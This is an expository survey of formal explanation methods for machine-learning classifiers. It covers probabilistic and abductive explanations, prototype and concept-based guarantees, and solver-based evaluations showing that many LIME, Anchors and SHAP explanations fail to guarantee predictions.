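With δ at 0.6, the algorithm can't remove any single feature, so it returns all four, even though the cover alone reaches the threshold. Izza and colleagues call such a set locally minimal, meaning that removing any one feature breaks the guarantee but removing several might not. In their experiments, locally minimal explanations were usually fully minimal.

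Computing the probability is harder than checking a strict guarantee, because it requires counting all the combinations that keep the prediction, while a single counterexample is enough to refute a strict explanation. For classifiers written as Boolean circuits, finding the smallest probabilistic explanation is hard for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine a search with such counting. Izza and colleagues consider these problems almost certainly out of reach for current solvers.

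Decision trees are much easier, because every input follows exactly one path. The algorithm can count the inputs on each path by multiplying the number of allowed values for each feature, then add up the counts. In one example from the paper, a strict explanation needs features 1 and 3. Fixing only feature 3 leaves 16 combinations, and 15 of them give the same prediction, so {3} is enough at a δ of 0.93.

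### Estimating a guarantee by sampling

Nobody has a comparable way to count for a large neural network, but sampling can estimate a probability for any model. Anchors does this for its rules. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies sampling to the relevant set of any attribution method. In that paper, "stability" is a property of the prediction, not a measure of how much an explanation changes between similar inputs.

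The test starts from an image that shows only the relevant set, with all other features set to zero. It then restores up to r of the hidden features, chosen at random from all such selections, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The stability rate is the share of selections that leave the prediction unchanged. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph that were enough for a network to predict "loggerhead sea turtle", but restoring three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

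To estimate the rate within a margin m, with a risk of at most q that the estimate is further off, the test needs

N ≥ ln(2/q) / (2m²)

samples. For a margin of 0.05 and a risk of 5%, that is 738 samples, regardless of the size of the network. If every sample keeps the prediction, 59 are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the selections would change it.

The second result shows only that selections that change the prediction are rare, but Jin and colleagues present it as a way to certify "hard stability", which requires that there are none. They divide each image into 196 patches and put 49 in the relevant set, which leaves 147 hidden. There are 10,879 ways to restore up to two of these, and any one hidden patch appears in only 147 of those selections, or 1.4%. If restoring one particular patch always changes the prediction, 59 sampled selections would all omit it about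 45% of the time.

An earlier method, in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023), does cover every selection. But its guarantee applies to a smoothed model, which averages predictions over copies of the input with some features randomly hidden. If each feature has a one in four chance of staying visible, the guarantee covers at most two added features, and the smoothing makes the model less accurate.

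The sampled test works on the original model. Jin and colleagues used it on Vision Transformer, an image network, where LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based explainers. On RoBERTa, a language model, the explainers' stability rates were hard to tell apart. Both models are transformers, unlike any of the verified image networks.

The test has the baseline problem again, because it sets hidden patches to zero. It also compares each prediction with the prediction for the relevant set alone. If the model predicts a different class for the full image, an explanation can have a high stability rate for the wrong class.

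### Explanations from a sample can contradict one another

Another shortcut is to check an explanation only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set of feature values then counts as an explanation if every input in the sample that has those values gets the same class, and no smaller subset would do. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier (2023), in *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations*, prove that no method of this kind can always satisfy two basic requirements:

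- Success: every input in the sample gets at least one explanation.
- Coherence: explanations for different classes can't both apply to the same input.

An example with three patients shows why. The model diagnoses flu in a patient with only a fever, measles in one with only a rash, and a cold in one with only a cough. Each diagnosis has two possible explanations, one naming the symptom that is present and the other naming the two that are absent. For flu, these are "fever" and "no rash and no cough".

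With three patients and two kinds of explanation, at least two patients must get the same kind. If both explanations name a present symptom, they both apply to someone with both symptoms. If both name absent symptoms, they both apply to someone with no symptoms. The model can give that person only one diagnosis, so at least one explanation is wrong. Listing all three symptoms for each patient would avoid the conflict, but such a list looks unnecessarily long based on the sample.

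Amgoud and colleagues therefore let the user give up one requirement. To keep coherence, their method treats each candidate explanation as an argument, finds which arguments conflict, and selects sets of compatible ones. Some inputs then go unexplained. In an example with seven inputs, the best sets explained six.

A coherent explanation can still be wrong. If the sample contains only two patients, one with both a fever and a cough and one with neither, then "fever" and "no fever" are coherent explanations for their diagnoses, even if the model uses only the cough.

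### Using coverage to discard redundant explanations

A strict explanation may become shorter if its proof only has to cover inputs that can exist, but this can also create many redundant explanations. Suppose a model uses only a patient's gender, and the proof assumes that only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "woman" and "pregnant" are then both correct explanations, even though the model doesn't use pregnancy.

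Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, remove such explanations by comparing their coverage, the set of possible inputs to which each one applies. "Pregnant" covers only some of the inputs that "woman" covers, so they discard it. In another of their examples, the model uses only the last feature, which is 1 exactly when at least half of the other features are 1. With 20 features, all equal to 1, any ten of the first 19 guarantee the prediction, which gives 92,378 explanations. Comparing coverage removes all of these and leaves only the last feature as an explanation.

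An explanation that relies on a constraint can fail when an input violates that constraint. If a clerk records a pregnant patient as a man, the model makes the other prediction even though the record contains "pregnant". Taking constraints into account also makes explanations harder to compute. Cooper and Amgoud propose versions that are easier to compute because they use a sample, but these lose coherence.

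### One explanation for several patients

An abductive explanation that includes a blood pressure of 140.0 guarantees nothing about a patient with 140.1. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples* lets each named feature vary within an interval, while the features outside the explanation can take any value. Distance-restricted explanations instead fix the named features and limit how much the others can change.

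To explain a group of inputs with the same predicted class, the method averages them and gives each feature an interval around its average. The width is a chosen multiple of the feature's standard deviation in the group. The deletion algorithm then uses the verifier Marabou to look for features whose intervals guarantee the class. If the model predicts a different class for the average input, or the intervals are too wide for any guarantee, the group has no explanation.

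The guarantee covers only inputs near the group's average, so it may exclude some members of the group. Suppose three patients have temperatures of 38, 39 and 40 degrees. At a multiple of 0.3, which the paper uses for a group of MNIST digits, the interval extends only about a quarter of a degree on either side of 39. If the explanation includes temperature, the guarantee does not cover the first and third patients. A larger multiple would include them but might leave no valid explanation.

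Another method starts from an ordinary explanation and widens each feature's interval as far as the verifier allows. This can take hundreds of verifier calls, and the features widened last may get no room to vary. For one piece of glass, the fixed-width method covered 43% of the region that the widened explanation covered, but it gave every named feature some room to vary.

### Guaranteeing the model's confidence

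Strict explanations guarantee the class but not the model's confidence. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, compute the lowest confidence the model could have in its prediction when the explanation's features are fixed. Their version of the deletion algorithm frees a feature only if this lowest confidence stays above a chosen threshold. Fixing more features can never reduce it, so the resulting explanation is always minimal, unlike with probabilistic explanations.

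For the university applicant, a threshold of 0.9 allows {W, G}, which guarantees a probability of at least 0.9057, but rules out the longer {W, F, E}. On four datasets, Chagas and colleagues found an explanation with a stronger guarantee and no extra features for 1% to 34% of predictions, depending on the dataset and class.

Higher thresholds usually required more features. The table gives averages for boosted trees and predictions of the positive class. For the confidence-aware explanations, the threshold was 75% of the model's original raw score, before conversion to a confidence between 0 and 1.

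| Dataset (features) | Original confidence | Ordinary: guaranteed confidence / features | Confidence-aware: guaranteed confidence / features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 / 3.5 | 0.81 / 5.3 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 / 4.9 | 0.84 / 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 / 3.3 | 0.99 / 8.0 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 / 13.3 | 0.89 / 19.1 |

Chagas and colleagues call the increase in length modest, but they measure it against the total number of features in the dataset. The Mushroom explanations more than doubled. The guarantee also covers only the model's own confidence score. If the model is overconfident, predictions with a guaranteed confidence of 0.89 may be right less than 89% of the time.

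### Prototypes instead of pixels

Some image networks explain their predictions with prototypes, which are characteristic parts of training images. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, measures how closely each region of a new image resembles each prototype. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, then multiplies these similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each class. Its explanation shows the prototypes with the highest similarities.

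*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can mislead. Its example is a network with five prototypes that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
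| Black back | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Both images score 115 for royal, but image 1 scores 47 for emperor and image 2 scores 137. An explanation that shows only the top prototype is "royal beak" for both images, with the same similarity of 8, although the network predicts different species.

An abductive latent explanation contains enough similarities to guarantee the class. The simplest algorithm adds prototypes in descending order of similarity and checks the worst case after each one. For image 1, with "royal beak" alone, the other similarities can be anything from 0 to 8, and in the worst case emperor wins 216 to 120. Adding "neck patch", the second highest at 3, limits the remaining three to between 0 and 3. Royal then wins 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so two prototypes are enough.

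A second approach uses known distances inside the network to limit what other distances can be. For example, if a region is at distance 2 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from another, the region must be between 3 and 7 from the second. Both algorithms need only simple arithmetic after the network has processed the image, so they avoid the computationally heavy verifier calls that pixel explanations require.

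The explanations were often long. With the first algorithm, they averaged 8.8 prototypes on MNIST, 41.4 on CIFAR-10 and 239.3 on photographs of 200 bird species. Except on MNIST, the ten highest-ranked prototypes were usually not enough. With distances, CIFAR-10 explanations averaged only 8.7 region-prototype pairs. On the bird photographs, correct predictions needed 671 pairs on average, and incorrect ones needed all 98,000. Soria and colleagues suggest that an unusually long explanation could be a sign that a prediction is uncertain.

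The guarantee is strict, but it concerns the similarities that the network computes. A small change to the pixels may alter those similarities, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The prototypes also have no names, so Soria and colleagues added labels such as "royal beak" to make the example readable. A user who guesses the wrong label will misunderstand a correct explanation.

### Named concepts

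Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, start from a list of named concepts, such as "harbour" and "forest". They locate these inside an image network with the help of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space:

1. Write captions that mention a concept and average CLIP's representations of them.
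2. Learn a linear map between the image network's internal representation and CLIP's.
3. Erase concepts from an image's representation, map the result back and see whether the network's prediction changes.

A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. The concept "harbour" was enough to explain some predictions of "ship", and "forest" was enough to explain some predictions of "deer".

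Checking every combination of 300 concepts is impossible. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. This lets them test a set of concepts with a single check, erasing all the others at once. They report evidence for this assumption, but where it fails, a set can pass the check even though erasing only some of the other concepts would change the prediction.

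The method also assumes that erasing one concept leaves the rest intact, but in practice erasure can alter other concepts. One of the three erasure techniques often changed the predictions of the VGG19 network before erasing anything, so Canizales and colleagues didn't use it for that network.

To test whether explanations apply beyond single images, they take images with the same outcome, such as correctly classified cats, and split them at random into two groups. Generalizability@K compares the K most common explanations in each group:

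Generalizability@K = explanations in both lists / explanations in either list

If K is 5 and the lists share four explanations, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. This score compares different images under the same model, unlike MeGe, which is also called "generalizability".

The most common explanations were similar in both groups in most cases, and ten or fewer explanations usually covered every image with a given outcome. But the experiments left out images whose predictions changed even when every concept was kept, so the coverage figures don't include the method's clearest failures.

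Some common explanations made little sense. For satellite images of farmland, "fairy" and "coal" were each enough for CLIP to predict annual crops. This may mean that the model relies on irrelevant patterns. For the other networks, the problem may instead be the linear map to CLIP, which Canizales and colleagues suggest as a possible reason why VGG19 had the least plausible explanations.

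## How do LIME, SHAP and Anchors compare with formally guaranteed explanations?

The solver that finds abductive explanations can also check explanations from other methods, such as LIME and Anchors. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used this check to sort explanations into three groups:

- An optimistic explanation is incorrect, because some input shares all the named features but belongs to another class.
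- A pessimistic explanation guarantees the prediction but contains unnecessary features.
- A realistic explanation guarantees the prediction and contains no unnecessary features, so it is an abductive explanation.

The university applicant has work experience (W), a first application (F), an exam pass (E) and good grades (G). {W, G} is a realistic explanation of her admission. {W, F, G} is pessimistic because F is unnecessary. {W, F} is optimistic because the model rejects someone who has those two features but lacks E and G. One query is enough to show that an explanation is incorrect, but finding unnecessary features takes more than one.

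### A pit viper and a toad

In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a small model sorts animals into seven types. It classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explains this with the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. But the dataset also includes a toad with none of these features, which the model classifies as an amphibian, so the rule fails for a real animal rather than an impossible combination of features.

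The rule also includes hair and teeth, which the model never uses. The model uses only tail, feathers, fins, backbone, milk, venom and whether the animal has six legs.

The solver can repair such a rule with a version of the deletion algorithm. It first tries to free the features outside the rule and then those inside it, to keep as much of the rule as possible. For the pit viper, it keeps milk and fins, drops hair and teeth, and adds feathers, backbone, legs and tail. With these six features fixed, "reptile" has the highest score even if the animal isn't venomous. Finding the repair with the fewest changes is a harder problem, and the algorithm doesn't always do so.

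### Most explanations of boosted trees were incorrect

Ignatiev and colleagues then checked LIME and Anchors on five tabular datasets. The models were boosted trees with 50 trees per class, and they tested every distinct record in each dataset, between 778 and 5,579 records. LIME's user must set how many features it names, so they used the size of a minimal explanation that the solver had already found.

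| Dataset | LIME: incorrect | LIME: redundant | LIME: minimal | Anchors: incorrect | Anchors: redundant | Anchors: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
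| German credit | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Anchors did well only on the lending data, where minimal explanations contained 1.4 features on average. On the other datasets, its rules were usually too short. The next table shows the rules' average length before and after the solver repaired the incorrect ones and trimmed the redundant ones.

| Dataset (features) | Anchors | After repair or trimming | Smallest possible |
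|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (12) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending (9) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (15) | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Compas (11) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German credit (21) | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

LIME had a different problem. It named as many features as a correct explanation needed, but usually not the right ones.

Checking an explanation took between 0.05 and 1.33 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, and repairing one took between 0.12 and 8.26 seconds. Finding the smallest explanation was much slower on the German credit data, at 63 seconds.

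"Incorrect" is a harsh label for LIME, because its top features are not meant to guarantee the prediction. Anchors offers something closer to a guarantee, but allows some exceptions. The label also applies equally to a rule with one exception and a rule that fails half the time.

### Precision and coverage

Anchors describes its rules with two numbers. Precision is the probability that the model predicts the same class for a random input that matches the rule. Coverage is the probability that a random input matches the rule at all. If all 16 possible applicants to the university are equally likely, the rules for the admitted applicant have these values:

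| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.625 | 50% |
| W and F | 0.75 | 25% |
| W and G | 1 | 25% |
| W, F and E | 1 | 12.5% |

La Malfa and colleagues prove that adding a feature to a rule never increases its coverage, so short explanations tend to apply to more inputs. With continuous features, such as word vectors, the coverage of any non-empty rule can drop to zero, because a random input almost never has exactly the values the rule requires.

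La Malfa and colleagues also prove that a robust explanation, which guarantees the prediction throughout a chosen region, has a precision of 1. Every input in the region that matches the explanation gets the same class, so a random draw from the region can't find an exception. If Anchors also samples inputs from outside the region, the precision can be lower.

A rule can have an estimated precision of 1 without guaranteeing the prediction. Suppose it leaves 20 yes/no features free, and the prediction changes for just one of their 1,048,576 combinations. The rule's true precision is above 0.999999, and 1,000 random samples would miss the exception 99.9% of the time, giving an estimated precision of exactly 1.

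### Counting the exceptions

To find out whether the exceptions to Anchors' rules are really that rare, someone has to count them. In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, did this for binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations are all either −1 or 1. Such a network can be written as a formula in true/false variables. A model counter is a program that counts the assignments that make a formula true ("model" here is the logicians' word for such an assignment). It gives the precision directly:

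precision = inputs that match the rule and get the same class / inputs that match the rule

They trained networks with about 25 neurons per layer on three of the datasets above and ran Anchors on 300 random inputs from each. Anchors reported an average precision of over 0.99. The table shows how far the counted precision fell short, first over all possible inputs and then over inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule.

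| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On the Adult data, the counted precision over all inputs was only about 0.65, so about a third of the inputs that matched a typical rule got the other class.

Part of the gap may arise because the two numbers measure different things. The count gives every combination of feature values the same weight, including combinations that no real person has, while Anchors estimates precision from its own samples. The counter is also approximate, and its settings guarantee only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, with a probability of at least 80%. But Narodytska and colleagues cite tests in which the typical error was about 4%, which is too small to explain a gap of 0.34.

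### High-precision rules for film reviews and tweets

La Malfa and colleagues also checked Anchors' rules on their networks for film reviews and tweets. They drew a box around each word's nearest neighbours, using 15 neighbours for the fully connected networks and 25 for the convolutional ones. They then used a verifier to test whether the prediction could change when the words outside the rule moved within their boxes.

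| Network and texts | Average precision reported by Anchors | Rules that were robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

They had expected the rules to do better, because the boxes are small compared with the range of replacement words that Anchors samples. But some failures may involve points in the boxes that don't correspond to any word. The samples were also small. If the first row covers 40 reviews, 12.5% is five rules.

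La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors wasn't designed to give such guarantees. Their repair only adds words, so it stays closer to the original rule than the repair for boosted trees, which can drop features. But it also keeps any words the rule didn't need. They illustrate the repairs with a few sentences but don't report the average number of words added.

### Can exact SHAP values mislead?

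SHAP gives features scores instead of selecting a set of them, so a solver can't directly check whether its answer is sufficient. Marques-Silva, Huang and their colleagues instead compare the scores with abductive explanations. They argue that a feature in no abductive explanation plays no part in the prediction and should score zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) showed that even exact Shapley values can give such a feature a nonzero score, so approximation in the SHAP software isn't the only cause.

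The smallest example comes from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. A model has two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs a number:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), and its output is 1. When x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is, so the only abductive explanation is {x1}.

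If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 1.25 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two possible orders:

score of x1 = ½ [ (1 − 0.75) + (1 − 1.25) ] = 0

score of x2 = ½ [ (1.25 − 0.75) + (1 − 1) ] = 0.25

Feature x1 guarantees the output but gets a score of zero, while x2 gets all the credit. Learning x1 first raises the average by 0.25 and learning it second lowers the average by 0.25, so the two effects cancel out. The score of x2 comes entirely from inputs where x1 is 0, but x1 is not 0 in the input being explained.

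The same thing can happen with an ordinary classifier. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a decision tree with four yes/no features. It predicts class 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, it predicts class 0, and the only abductive explanation consists of the last three features. But the first feature's Shapley value is the largest in magnitude, at 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

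They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, and the last column assumes the paper counts each problem at most once per input. The table ignores the signs of the scores.

| Problem | Functions with at least one such input | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A feature in no abductive explanation has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
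| A feature in no abductive explanation outscores one that is in some | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A feature in some abductive explanation has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| A feature in no abductive explanation has the highest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The percentages of functions overstate how often the problem affects a single prediction. Most of these functions are also very unlike trained models, so the percentages don't measure how often SHAP misleads people in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with misleading rankings exist for arbitrarily many features, but it doesn't establish how common they are.

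### Do Shapley values answer another question?

A defender of SHAP can reply that it was never meant to find sufficient features. *We need to explain our explanations* argues that a feature's importance depends on how the user sets up the Shapley calculation, and that different valid set-ups answer different questions. In the two-feature example, SHAP measures how much each value shifts the average output. For someone who knows neither feature, learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, so x2 is informative in that sense.

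The sign of the score also matters. In the decision tree, learning that the first feature is 0 doubles the probability of class 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, so the feature's positive score correctly shows that this value counts against the prediction of class 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence of the score because the first feature plays no role in producing or changing the prediction. That is true for this input, but they assume that a feature is important only if it helps to guarantee or change the prediction.

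SHAP scores also depend on the input distribution. If x2 is 1 for 90% of inputs in the two-feature example, independently of x1, the scores become −0.2 for x1 and 0.05 for x2, so x1 now has the larger absolute score. The abductive explanation is still {x1}, because it doesn't depend on how common each input is. Changing the distribution doesn't fix SHAP in general, because the problem would return with other outputs for the two inputs where x1 is 0.

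The reply therefore supports the calculation better than the way people read it. A doctor who sees a score of zero next to a symptom will probably conclude that the symptom didn't matter, not that its effects cancelled out in an average. *We need to explain our explanations* proposes a card that discloses the settings used to compute a set of Shapley values, but the card would help only readers who understand those settings.

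### Shapley values based on sufficiency

Marques-Silva and colleagues don't want to abandon Shapley values altogether. They blame the value function, the rule that assigns a number to each set of known features. They replace SHAP's average output with

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature's score is then the share of orderings in which fixing it completes a sufficient set. In the two-feature example, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. The university applicant's four features can be ordered in 24 ways. Work experience and good grades each complete a sufficient set in eight of them, so each scores 1/3. The other two features each do so in four, so each scores 1/6.

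Under the new scores, a feature that appears in no abductive explanation always gets zero. This is also true of the indices that Biradar and colleagues use to combine abductive explanations, but Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva point out in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that those indices aren't Shapley values. Unlike SHAP scores, the new scores don't reflect how much a feature changes the model's confidence, and they can't show that a feature counted against the prediction because they are never negative.

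Marques-Silva and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, estimates its scores from random orderings of the features, because computing them exactly would require checking every set of features. Running a solver for each check would still take too long, so nuSHAP uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a set of features is sufficient for the prediction, as Amgoud and colleagues' sample-based explanations do.

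This makes nuSHAP fast and lets it work with any model, but if the sample is unrepresentative, nuSHAP can assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets, using 50 inputs from each, and on 20 MNIST digits. Both programs used the same samples. They compared the five highest-ranked features, giving the most weight to the top of the list, and report essentially no correlation between the two rankings. This shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, at least on these datasets. It doesn't show which ranking is better, because nuSHAP's ranking is correct only by its own definition of importance.

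### When is sufficiency the right standard?

A rejected loan applicant who wants to know whether the stated reasons determined the decision needs a sufficient explanation. Otherwise, another applicant could match every stated reason and still get the loan. SHAP may be more useful to a developer who wants to know which features usually push the model's output up or down, even though the features it ranks highest don't guarantee the prediction.

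The result of the check also depends on which inputs it covers. The gaps that Narodytska and colleagues found shrank when they counted only nearby inputs. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds a context indicator, a second function that marks which inputs are realistic, and an explanation fails the check only if a realistic input contradicts it. The toad would still refute the rule about reptiles, but a feathered fish would not count. As with other constraints, an explanation that passes can still be wrong for a real input that the indicator mistakenly excludes.

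The strict check also works only on models that a solver or verifier can handle. The text networks and the binarised networks were both small. LIME, Anchors and some versions of SHAP need only a model's outputs, so people can use them on far larger models. These studies don't show whether the explanations fail more or less often on those larger models.

A single counterexample can refute an explanation of a model of any size. A hospital that uses a large network could search its records for a patient who matches an Anchors rule but got a different prediction, though finding none wouldn't prove the rule.
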